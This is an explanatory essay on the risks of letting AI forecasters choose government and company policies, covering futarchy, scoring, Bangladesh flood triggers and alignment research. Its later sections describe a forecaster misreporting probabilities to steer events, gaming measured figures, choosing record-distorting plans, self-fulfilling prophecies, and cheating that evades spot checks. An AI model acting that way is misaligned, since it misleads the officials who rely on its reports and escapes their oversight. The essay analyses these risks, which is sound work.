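# Running Government and Organisational Decisions Through AI Forecasting Systems: The Risks

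## What it would mean to run decisions by AI forecasts

An AI forecaster is an AI system, today usually a language model with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. Hedge funds and companies already buy such forecasts as advice. Some writers propose a larger role, in which people would choose only the goals of a government, company or charity, and the forecasts would determine its policies. The idea comes from futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposed system of government, in which voters' representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine the policies. No government works this way, so the evidence on the risks comes mostly from theory, forecasting contests, small trials and older predictive systems.

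### From a goal to a scored forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants to cut hospital waiting times and can fund only one of two plans. Plan A pays existing hospitals to run their operating theatres in the evenings and at weekends. Plan B builds separate surgical centres that do only routine operations, such as hip replacements and cataracts. The case and its figures are invented.

The goal of getting patients treated sooner is too vague to forecast. The ministry needs a specific measure, such as the share of patients who start treatment within 18 weeks of referral, as reported in official statistics for the last quarter of 2028. Without the date, the cut-off and the source, the ministry and its critics could argue for years over whether a forecast came true. The ministry then lists the options. A careful ministry would add "change nothing" to the two plans, because unlisted options don't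 get forecasts.

The AI forecaster now gives a conditional forecast for each plan, which is a forecast of the outcome if the ministry adopts that plan. It gives a 62% chance that the share reaches three quarters of patients under Plan A and a 48% chance under Plan B. The ministry picks Plan A, carries it out and, early in 2029, compares the forecast with the published figure.

Choosing the plan with the higher forecast makes sense only if the plans cost the same and nothing matters beyond the outcome being forecast. If Plan A costs £200 million more, someone still has to decide whether fourteen percentage points are worth the money. Only the forecast for the chosen plan can be checked against what happened, so nobody finds out whether 48% was a good estimate for Plan B.

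Ministries already measure and score policies badly without AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British probation reform of 2014 in which the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a single company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. A forecaster that had confidently predicted a fall in the share would have scored very well, even though the policy failed.

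### How an AI forecaster gets its number

Most of these systems are ordinary frontier models inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process using prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents (helper copies that each do part of the work). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried one from the company FutureSearch. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, based on 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

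It also explained that a remedy would have to work against more than 200 viruses, get through trials and approval in time, win over people who do not much mind a cold, and show up in statistics that the United States does not routinely collect. Splitting the question this way makes the low figure easier to understand, because four independent requirements, each with an even chance, would all be met only about 6% of the time. A rival system from the firm Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts agree closely, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since all three may draw on the same published material and nobody can score them before 2040.

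A single run is also less reliable than its exact percentage suggests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system with several agents, describes individual runs as so unstable that they make benchmark results unreliable. In that system, each agent searches independently, choosing each query based on earlier results, and settles on one probability. A supervising agent then reconciles the answers, often by looking up a base rate (how often events of this kind happen) or checking a claim an agent made. Finally, the system applies a statistical correction.

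Other designs pool several forecasts into one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites earlier work that took nine forecasts per question, from three models under three kinds of prompt, and compared the median with other averages. If five runs on Plan A gave 55, 58, 62, 66 and 81%, the median would be 62%, while the mean would be about 64% because of the 81% run.

The reasons behind a forecast matter to a ministry nearly as much as the probability itself, and the Hindustan Times lists explicit reasoning among the traits that help these systems persuade decision-makers. It is less clear how far those reasons determine the probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) argues that existing agents gather plenty of evidence but often weigh it only as a narrative, so a reader cannot trace how it led to the probability. The paper's own system starts from a base probability derived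 from an explicit model and adjusts it factor by factor. *LEAP* (2026) has the language model judge each piece of evidence separately, then combines the judgments with a formula.

The simplest formula of this kind is Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds. If 40% of past overtime schemes hit their target, the starting odds are 2 to 3. If a signed agreement with the surgeons is three times as common among schemes that succeed as among those that fail, then once the surgeons sign, the odds become 6 to 3, or a probability of 67%. An official who doubts the "three times" can change it and see how the result changes, which she cannot do with an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

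Price is a large part of the appeal. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters takes a week and sometimes costs more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A ministry that would pay for forecasts on two plans at the higher price could get them for two hundred at the lower one.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Imagine that the ministry's forecaster had earlier answered three questions:

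| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the nurses accept the pay offer by June? | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Will the new hospital open on time? | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| Will flu admissions break the record? | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |

The average is 0.41 divided by 3, or about 0.14, and the late hospital accounts for most of it. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

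A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should come true. It takes roughly 84 independent questions at the 70% level to distinguish such a forecaster from one whose "70%" events happen only 60% of the time, if the gap is to be two standard errors wide. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the need for many diverse and difficult questions, and automates writing and resolving them.

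A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless to the ministry. If 30% of waiting-list schemes succeed, a system that gave every scheme a 30% chance would be calibrated and would have a respectable Brier score of 0.21. But it would give Plan A and Plan B the same chance, and to choose between them the ministry needs a forecaster that can tell which plan is more likely to succeed.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the index used by ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasts. Perfect foresight earns 100, and a constant answer of 50% earns 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, well above guessing but far from perfect foresight. A forecaster could earn the human score by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not, which corresponds to a Brier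 score of about 0.10.

### Goals, means and what alignment adds

The proposal to let forecasts select policies depends on distinguishing two kinds of aim. A terminal goal is something people want for its own sake, and a sub-goal is a policy or step they choose because they expect it to serve a terminal goal. Plan A is a sub-goal. Shorter waits are presumably one too, because people want them for the sake of less pain, fewer deaths and less time off work. The ministry has to stop asking "why" at some point and give the forecaster a goal, which the forecaster then uses to select policies. If that goal is shorter waiting times, the forecaster will select whatever it predicts will shorten them, and whether that still relieves pain depends on how well the ministry chose the goal.

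The division also assumes that the forecaster is aligned, which here means that it reports what it expects and does not use its reports to steer events. Misalignment differs from error. A forecaster with poor data might put Plan A at 62% when the evidence supports 50%. A misaligned forecaster might internally estimate 50% but report 62%, because its training rewarded outcomes that Plan A makes more likely. When it makes the decision, the ministry sees the same number in both cases. Harford cites Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Her point applies to the owners of forecasting systems as much as to the systems, since a company that sells forecasts to a ministry may have its own interest in which plan wins.

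### Four degrees of delegation

"Running decisions by forecasts" can mean quite different arrangements, and the risks depend on which one a government adopts.

| Degree | What happens to the waiting-times plans | What it takes to go against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Ministers read the two percentages along with costs, staff views and legal advice | An ordinary decision |
| Default | Plan A goes ahead unless an official overrules it | A reason, and someone willing to sign it |
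| Binding rule | A rule fixed in advance commits the ministry to the plan with the higher probability | A change to the rule |
| Option-writing | The AI system also drafts the plans that it then forecasts | An idea from outside the list |

Option-writing belongs at the end of this scale, although a ministry could combine it with any of the other arrangements. If the system drafts a thousand plans and shows the minister the best three, it has done most of the choosing before she reads anything, even if she decides freely among the three.

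Governments' publicly known use of AI forecasts appears to be as input to decisions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a news agency report from October 2026, mentions in passing that the London firm Mantic has worked for the British government, but names no department or decision. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports a slightly stronger claim from an investor on Mantic's board, that some government agencies have already integrated the firm's AI. Mantic declined to name its customers. "Integrated" could mean anything from a subscription that an analyst consults once a week to a default in the sense above, and an investor has an incentive to make the use sound more extensive.

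Defra, the British environment department, has at least asked what actions a forecast should trigger. Its contract notice, *CSD19 Integrative Foresight and Forecasting*, covers threats such as animal and plant disease under the heading "biothreat". The work includes defining thresholds for early action and testing how existing decision-making responds to crossed thresholds and to superforecasting more broadly. The notice does not present this as an AI project.

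### Aid that a flood forecast releases

Humanitarian aid already has binding rules, though they rely on a different sort of forecaster. The *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work, sets out the scheme for monsoon floods in Bangladesh. OCHA and its partners agree the triggers, the money and the actions before the season begins, and the forecast then determines whether the money is released.

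The trigger has two stages, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). Agencies get ready when the Global Flood Awareness System, an international river-forecasting service, forecasts, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the Brahmaputra's flow at Bahadurabad will exceed a level expected once in ten years. Activation then depends on a forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre of the water level one to five days ahead.

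On 4 July 2024 the forecasts met the triggers. Alhassan reports that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alerts, on top of $2.3 million from partners. That is enough time to confirm a reading but hardly enough to reconsider whether to pay. The World Food Programme says the action started four days before the flood, and the Financial Protection Forum reports that it reached 478,140 people.

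The rule also holds money back. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* records that the first version released $5.2 million in 2020, mainly for cash transfers, days after its adoption. The fund raised the allocation to $7.5 million for 2021 and 2022, but paid out nothing because the rivers stayed below the thresholds. An evaluation of the 2020 payments, which Alhassan summarises, found that recipients were more likely to evacuate their families and livestock and less likely to suffer heavy asset losses. A sister scheme for cyclones works the same way. OCHA describes forecasts and triggers that "automatically enable" an agreed plan, with $8,026,987 arranged in advance.

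This is real delegation, but it is much easier than choosing between Plan A and Plan B. The forecasts come from river models that predict one physical quantity and are tested against the monsoon every year. Giving households cash does not change the height of the river, so the forecast does not need to be conditional on the payment. People designed the only option in advance. They also made the value judgement when they chose 50% for the readiness stage, accepting that close to half of the preparations at that level would be needless. A health ministry, by contrast, would need its forecaster to predict how surgeons, managers and patients would respond to a plan that nobody has yet tried there.

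No public body appears to have announced that it lets a language model's forecasts bind a policy choice, or even set the default. Governments are further still from having these systems write the policy options, though the technology is developing. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, told a news agency in a report carried by The Straits Times that the most advanced models now formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. That is still some way short of drafting a policy, such as a plan to cut waiting times.

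## The view that forecasters should choose the means and voters the ends

In Bangladesh, a forecast can trigger the release of money for one kind of flood. Hanson would go much further and use betting prices to decide nearly every question of national policy. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". This section starts with his argument because the case for making policy this way with AI builds on it.

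### Why Hanson would take policy away from politicians

In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that many poor countries are poor because they adopted "dumb policies" that hurt almost everyone there. Rich countries adopt such policies too. Usually somebody understood the harm beforehand, but the government did not listen.

As evidence for this view, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) reports that only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. When the public and experts disagreed on tariffs and immigration, policy tended to follow public opinion. Governments that consulted academics often wanted support for a decision they had already made.

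The weak point in Hanson's argument is his claim that countries would rarely adopt bad policies if everyone knew they were bad. A tariff can last for decades even when its costs are common knowledge, because the few firms that benefit lobby harder than the many shoppers it harms. Hanson answers that futarchy would still be worth having if it fixed the information problem without making the other failures much worse.

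He would not simply put the experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most. A betting market doesn't appoint anyone. "Those who know they are not relevant experts shut up," he writes, and those who don't know it lose money until they stop betting too.

Hanson's evidence that markets forecast well is decent but narrow. Betting markets came closer than national polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Eight is a small sample, and polls measure opinion on the day, so beating them is not very impressive. Hanson also admits that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, which are the rivals that matter most for policy.

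### How the bets compare two policies

Representatives would begin by defining a welfare measure, which Hanson calls GDP+. His simplest version averages the square root of GDP over future years, with each later year counting for a few percent less. Another version takes the square root separately for each group in the population and adds up the results, which favours the poor. If one group's income is 100 and another's is 10,000, an extra 21 for the poorer group raises the total by 1, as much as an extra 201 for the richer group. Representatives could also include health, leisure, the environment or happiness.

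Traders then bet on the measure under each policy. For the health ministry choosing between Plan A and Plan B, a contract could pay £1 multiplied by the share of patients who start treatment within 18 weeks. If 74% do, it pays 74p. Traders buy and sell the contract in two markets, one conditional on the ministry adopting Plan A and the other on it adopting Plan B.

Suppose the Plan A contract costs 70p and a surgeon expects the share to reach 78%. She buys 1,000 contracts for £700. If the ministry adopts something else, the exchange cancels the trade and returns her £700. If it adopts Plan A and she is right, she collects £780. If the share is only 65%, she collects £650 and loses £50. Her buying also raises the price a little, which passes some of her knowledge on to the ministry.

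The refund means that the price does not depend on how likely Plan A is. Write N for the adoption of a new policy and W for the welfare measure, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Traders exchange an asset that pays $W if N happens for some fraction of an asset that pays $1 if N happens. The first is worth P(N) × E[W|N], the probability of adoption times the expected welfare given adoption. The second is worth P(N). Dividing one by the other leaves E[W|N], the conditional forecast. (Whether this also shows what the policy would cause is a separate problem.)

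The chance of adoption still affects how hard people work on the question. If Plan A has a 2% chance of adoption, the £80 the surgeon hopes to make has an expected value of only £1.60, too little to justify an evening's reading. Hanson concedes that traders profit little from supporting unlikely proposals, but replies that every political system has a similar fault.

Conditional prices of this kind have existed for elections. In 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange, always implied that some other Republican would have won a larger share of the vote against Bill Clinton than the nominee, Bob Dole.

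### When a price becomes law

Under Hanson's basic rule, a proposal becomes law at once when the market's estimate of welfare with the policy is clearly higher than its estimate without it. "Clearly" could mean, for example, that the gap is at least twice the spread between the best offers to buy and to sell, in each of two consecutive weeks. Anyone could make a proposal for a fee of $100,000 and would get ten times the fee back if the proposal passed.

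A second market, in which traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later, could block the law. A plan that shortened waiting times by striking patients off the list might raise welfare as currently measured. Traders who expected the legislature to close that loophole within the year could profit by betting against the plan, and their bets would stop it. Courts would also reject policies that violated a bill of rights or interfered with how the government measures welfare.

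Most decisions are far too small to move a national statistic. Hanson proposes letting the markets approve a general rule, for example that a city builds any stadium if a market on that stadium predicts it would raise regional welfare.

People would therefore keep the measure, the constitution and the courts, but lose the power to reject a policy merely because they disliked it. Anyone who objected to a policy would have to get the objection written into the measure or the constitution, or persuade the traders.

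A rich person could try to get a policy adopted by pushing up its price in the market. Hanson replies that other traders can easily profit by pushing the price back, so on average a manipulator only adds noise, and he cites laboratory experiments in support. This requires other traders who have plenty of money and are paying attention, and a market on surgical centres might not have many of them.

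### A market on dismissing the chief executive

Hanson's favourite example needs no welfare measure, because a company already has a share price. He argues that boards seem to wait too long before dismissing a bad chief executive, who has often picked the directors. In his example, an imaginary company called OldTek sets up two markets in its own shares. Trades in the first stand only if the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the second only if he stays.

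The company's charter then requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the quarter's last week, the best offer to buy in the first market is above the lowest offer to sell in the second. A junior employee, "Disgruntled Jones", can trade anonymously on what he sees at work, and he makes money if the board dismisses the chief executive and OldTek prospers. The chief executive has to trade under his own name, so everyone can discount trades he makes to save his job.

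Hanson told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2014) that he could set up such markets for the Fortune 500 companies for roughly $1 million, though this figure was a guess. He was still arguing for decision markets in a May 2026 interview, Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson's *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*. Nobody built the market on chief executives. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* (September 2026) attributes this partly to a lack of trading, and also to problems of incentives and causality.

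### AI in place of the missing traders

The 2026 essay *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* explains that there is little trading because skilled traders make their money from people who bet for fun, and those people tend to bet on things like football. Sport accounts for about 65% of the volume on the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, while science and technology account for about 1.2%. Someone who wants a price on a clinical trial could subsidise the market, but everyone else would then get the forecast free.

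Traders may also avoid questions that take a long time to resolve, because their money could earn more elsewhere. A trader who expects to gain 5% over a year will buy government bonds instead if they pay 6%. Hanson's design pays out in index-fund shares or inflation-linked bonds, so that stakes earn a return until the question is resolved. This solves the problem of lost returns, but it does not make people want to spend a week researching surgical centres.

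AI forecasters could do that research. This is the main argument for AI futarchy, in which AI forecasters replace the human traders or trade alongside them. An operator can copy an AI forecaster and assign it to any question, however dull. *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, who expects useful information "even on markets with $10 of volume". Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question, including questions from the public.

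The other half of the argument is that people would stay in charge, because voters and their representatives would still choose the terminal goals, including which harms they refuse to accept along the way. Under the proposal, the forecaster must be aligned, developers must test it extensively, and individuals, charities and companies should first run a good part of their own affairs this way on a small scale.

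If alignment is essential, as these conditions suggest, dividing ends from means does not by itself keep people in control, because a forecaster that slanted its answers about means could steer a country towards ends that nobody voted for. The division is also less clean than the slogan suggests, and the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. For example, someone who wants a happy and virtuous life does not see living it as merely a means to that goal.

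Companies' experience with internal prediction markets suggests that managers may also resist letting forecasters choose the means. Google ran more than 100 such markets, with a fifth of its staff taking part, and many other large firms tried similar schemes, but *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* reports that almost none lasted. Managers preferred control to accuracy, and some divisions wanted to keep their information to themselves. The essay expects AI traders to do better because they don't need hundreds of employees to participate and the results can stay private. That deals with low turnout and leaks, but managers who disliked giving up decisions to their colleagues' bets have no obvious reason to prefer giving them up to software.

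### Buterin's competing models and Gooen's watched leaders

In 2025 Buterin proposed a different design, in which many AI systems compete to answer questions and a human-run mechanism checks some of the answers. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, explains the idea with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and finishes only 100. AI models can grade all of them, and comparing their grades with her 100 shows which models to trust with the rest. The post invites entries to two competitions of this kind, one to divide money among open-source software projects and one to identify fake accounts.

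The attraction is speed, since the teacher can check a model this afternoon, whereas the health ministry has to wait until 2029. But the models then learn to match her judgement, and the policies a panel approves of may not be the ones that work.

Spot checks are also better at catching a model that is often wrong than one that cheats occasionally. If the model got a tenth of the assignments wrong, the teacher would find about ten mistakes in the hundred she checked. If it graded honestly except for five assignments it had a reason to favour, and she picked her hundred at random, there would be about a 41% chance that she checked at least one of the five. A system that influences thousands of policies might need to distort only one, and spot checks could miss it.

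Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes Buterin as calling "AI becomes the government" dystopian, because it produces "slop" while AI is weak and is "doom-maximizing" once AI is strong. He thinks democratic bodies are mainly short of attention. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critique from a rival voting project, reports that in February 2026 he suggested personal AI agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote for her in online organisations. This may help with low turnout, but it also brings AI into the voting on values, which Hanson reserves for people.

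Ozzie Gooen wants AI to supervise leaders. In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, he asks how anyone could be sure, with 99.99% reliability, that a team of 20 people would never take a bribe or deliberately deceive. Human supervisors cannot watch that closely, and few executives would accept constant observation. Gooen would have limited AI systems, without executive powers, monitor communications and flag misconduct, and would require both a human and an AI to authorise sensitive actions. Governments could then raise the standards for AI companies step by step, and let them build more powerful systems only as they met each standard.

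Gooen responds to the objection that this puts AI into positions of power by saying that weak, restricted systems can do much of the work. He tells a reader that the plan is "augmenting" existing institutions and would not replace top executives any time soon. Gooen shares Hanson's low opinion of how leaders perform but leaves the decisions with them.

His 99.99% standard would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. Few leadership teams face that many serious temptations, and the ones of most interest are not much alike.

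### What happens to a forecaster that is wrong

A trader who is wrong loses money, and with it some of her influence over the next price. When a ministry consults a single AI forecaster, no similar mechanism reduces the forecaster's influence after its mistakes, so it can be wrong for years and still have as much influence on every decision.

FutureSearch's test illustrates what is missing. The company put Hanson's question to its own system for eight firms. The system forecast each firm's earnings per share three years ahead, once assuming the board keeps the chief executive and once assuming it replaces them. Running all eight took about 20 minutes and cost about $30. For every firm, the median forecast was lower with a replacement, although at Tesla the difference was only two cents.

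FutureSearch stresses that the result is stable. In two runs, the difference pointed the same way in 15 of 16 cases, although a system can also repeat a mistake consistently. The result also depended on the wording. An earlier exercise, which offered named successors who were willing to take the job, had found replacements that would add value at several of these companies.

The company also asked for a forecast that did not mention the board's choice. Since the board must either keep the chief executive or replace him, the median of this forecast should fall between the medians for those two cases.

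| Company | Plain forecast | If the board keeps the CEO | If the board replaces the CEO | Plain forecast within range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $5.93 | $7.13 | $5.93 | Yes, at the edge |
| Intuit | $26.80 | $24.83 | $23.00 | No |
| Adobe | $24.30 | $23.33 | $22.53 | No |
| Bank of America | $5.98 | $6.08 | $5.89 | Yes |
| 3M | $9.40 | $9.50 | $8.63 | Yes |
| Disney | $7.58 | $7.48 | $6.98 | No |
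| Tesla | $2.00 | $2.35 | $2.33 | No |
| UnitedHealth | $25.85 | $24.37 | $22.83 | No |

Five of the eight plain forecasts fall outside the range. If these were market prices, a trader would profit from the Intuit row within minutes. She would sell a contract on Intuit's earnings for $26.80, and agree to buy the same contract for $24.83 if the chief executive stays and for $23.00 if he goes. The exchange would cancel the purchase whose condition was not met, and the other would cover the contract she had sold. She would keep at least $1.97 whatever the board did. Such trades would bring the three prices into line.

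FutureSearch reasonably finds the plain forecasts reassuring, because they moved little compared with the wide uncertainty around each figure. But at Intuit the mismatch is larger than the $1.83 effect of dismissal that the exercise was meant to measure.

Supporters of AI forecasting can reply that a government doesn't have to rely on one system. It could run many competing systems, score them, and pay the developers of the good ones. Forecasting tournaments already do scoring on this scale. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran 173 bots on 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 tournament.

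Scoring can also reduce the influence of inaccurate forecasters, as markets do when traders lose money. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weight, and after each question the government multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the first gave that outcome 80% and the second gave it 50%, the first now has 62% of the total weight. After ten questions like that, it has 99%. Some readers of *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* conclude that markets are unnecessary, and one would instead ask five AI systems a couple of times each and take the median. Alexander would keep the markets because developers or governments may bias their own systems, and he would trust the AI that wins money from the others.

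Both versions rely on the rivals making different mistakes. If every forecaster's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Averaging 100 forecasts therefore cuts the typical error to 10% of its original size if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 71% if the correlation is 0.5, and adding another thousand forecasters hardly reduces it further. AI forecasters that run on a few frontier models and read the same news could well have errors this correlated, so Alexander's hundreds of agents might be no more accurate than a handful of independent forecasters.

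The reply also depends on the scores arriving in time to be useful. By the time anyone can score a forecast about 2029, the developers will have retired the models that made it, so the government would have to choose its forecasters by their record on questions that resolve sooner. Human traders face the same wait, but their money is at risk until the question resolves.

Payment is also less straightforward. The prize goes to the company that runs the AI forecaster, and that company has a reason to build an accurate one only if the prize is worth more than it could gain from a slanted forecast. A £1 million prize would do little to discourage slanting by a firm that stood to win a £200 million contract under Plan B. Hanson's traders also have conflicts of interest, and he relies on other traders to bet against them. A pool of AI forecasters would need enough independent owners to counter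 slanted forecasts in the same way.

Even an honest and varied pool of AI forecasters would lack what Disgruntled Jones knows about OldTek, which isn't on any website. A market pays him to act on that information, but an AI forecaster can use it only if someone provides it. Paying for secrets also tempts people to misuse them. *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* describes an American special forces soldier who bet $30,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and made more than $400,000 before prosecutors indicted him. A government that replaced its traders with AI would no longer tempt soldiers this way, but it would need another way to get information from people like Jones.

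## The view that forecasters must first be shown to be aligned

The proposal for AI futarchy requires developers to align the forecaster before a government relies on it. Alignment matters even though the forecaster only gives probabilities and cannot spend money or sign contracts. A health ministry can do both, and if it has committed to choosing whichever option has the higher forecast, the forecaster has real power over hospitals.

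Some people insist that AI forecasters be shown to be aligned before anyone relies on them. They accept that the forecasts may be accurate, but worry that a forecaster might predict what the official figures will show when the ministry cares about what happens to patients. It might also give a false answer while holding the information for a true one, or slant its forecasts to bring about an outcome it prefers. Here, a system "holds" information if its predictions depend on that information, and "prefers" an outcome if it reliably gives the answers that lead to that outcome. Nearly all the evidence is theoretical: thought experiments, proofs and one small simulation.

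### Predicting the figures instead of the patients

The ministry's target is for the published share of patients starting treatment within 18 weeks to reach three quarters. Suppose that under Plan A, the plan for evening and weekend operations, hospitals would find it easier to remove long-waiting patients from the list than to operate on them. A good forecaster would take the removals into account and might give Plan A an 80% chance of meeting the target. If the published figure then reached three quarters, the forecaster would earn an excellent Brier score even though thousands of people were still waiting for hip replacements.

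This forecaster even counts as aligned in the sense used so far, because it answers the ministry's question, reports what it expects, and doesn't try to steer anything.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that language models have a built-in version of this problem. They describe such a model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. A user can give the model a news report that Plan A succeeded and ask what happened next. She can't give it the fact that Plan A succeeded, because the model only receives text, and someone could have faked the report.

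Another problem arises if the system also writes the plans. If an official asks for the plan that ended waiting lists within a year, the model has to infer who could have written it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from top human players, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a program. Similarly, the more extraordinary the plan, the more likely the model is to attribute it to a powerful AI, possibly one with hostile aims. In that case, the official would receive a prediction of what a hostile AI would write to persuade a ministry.

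They advise asking only for work that capable people could have produced. This part of the argument is speculative, and it hardly applies to a request for an ordinary theatre schedule, which many people could plausibly have written.

A more likely danger comes from searching through many plans. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary "SmartVault" that guards a diamond. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for the sequence with the best-looking footage and carries it out. If swapping the diamond for a fake produces equally good footage, the search may well choose that sequence, even though no part of the machine has theft as a goal.

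A ministry that let AI draft the options and committed itself to the one with the highest forecast would have built much the same machine. Suppose one plan in 500 would improve the waiting-time figure mainly by distorting the records. If the ministry compares two plans, there is a 0.4% chance that at least one is of this kind. If the system drafts a thousand, the chance rises to about 86%, and since distorting records is often easier than treating people, such a plan may well get the highest forecast.

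### Asking for what the figures leave out

The ministry could also ask whether patients will get treatment sooner or only be removed from the list. The forecaster must represent the removals somewhere to have forecast the figure correctly, but training it to report them is difficult.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that developers add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions in plain language. Developers can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, such as old waiting-list schemes that auditors have fully examined. A "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into words, would do as well on these cases as a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence and gives that as its answer.

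The translator and the simulator give the same answers on the audited schemes, so training does not favour the translator. If the auditors made mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them. Their answers differ on a new and complicated plan. The translator's answer includes the removals, while the simulator's answer to the ministry is that patients will get treatment sooner, because an official looking at the published figures would think so.

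The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an extreme example of this in an invented exchange. A user asks a model of the second kind for an important superintelligent insight and gets the answer that all problems are the fault of his outgroup. A minister who asked the same model why waiting lists had grown would presumably get an answer that blamed the previous government.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that training could plausibly produce the simulator. Their method is a game in which one player proposes a way of training and another looks for a plausible case in which it would fail. One such case is enough to reject the proposal. That standard makes sense for a machine whose plans nobody can follow. Hospital schemes are easier to inspect, and random audits, patient surveys and death records would expose most removals. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors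 help, but expect sufficiently sophisticated plans to get round them.

Their institute, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a contest for solutions. Among the honourable mentions, *ELK prize results* lists a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the institute's later approach, which tries to tell whether the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for the normal reason or because someone will tamper with the camera. In the ministry's case, this method would raise an alarm whenever the forecast improvement did not come from operations.

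### Making events easier to predict

So far the forecaster has had no influence on events except through its accuracy. The Predict-O-Matic, a fictional machine from a 2019 story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, is built to predict accurately, but readers of the story worked out how it could come to make self-fulfilling prophecies that nobody had programmed it to make. Training keeps whatever scored well, and forecasts that help make themselves true score well, so the machine can gradually drift into making them. If it learns to anticipate this drift, it may start making them immediately.

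*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) suggests that a forecasting machine might not recognise itself. Its model of the world might include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic without connecting that predictor to its own calculations. Such a machine would have no reason to use its influence. But a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how its forecasts could still cause harm. Suppose the ministry's forecaster has learned from news coverage that a famous forecaster predicts failure for most hospital schemes and is usually right. It takes this as evidence that Plan A will fail, and predicts failure. Surgeons read the forecast and don't sign up, which makes the plan more likely to fail.

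A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief, as with the Brier score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event, and quotes a 1956 paper that states this assumption outright. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption and prove that the best-scoring report then generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

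The ministry's choice between plans shows how large the difference can be. The forecaster gets no score for options the ministry rejects. Suppose the forecaster's actual estimates of the chance of reaching the target are the original 62% under Plan A and 48% under Plan B, and 5% if nothing changes.

| Option | What the system expects | Expected Brier score if honest and adopted | Report that gets the best score |
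|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 62% | 0.24 | 4% |
| Plan B | 48% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Change nothing | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |

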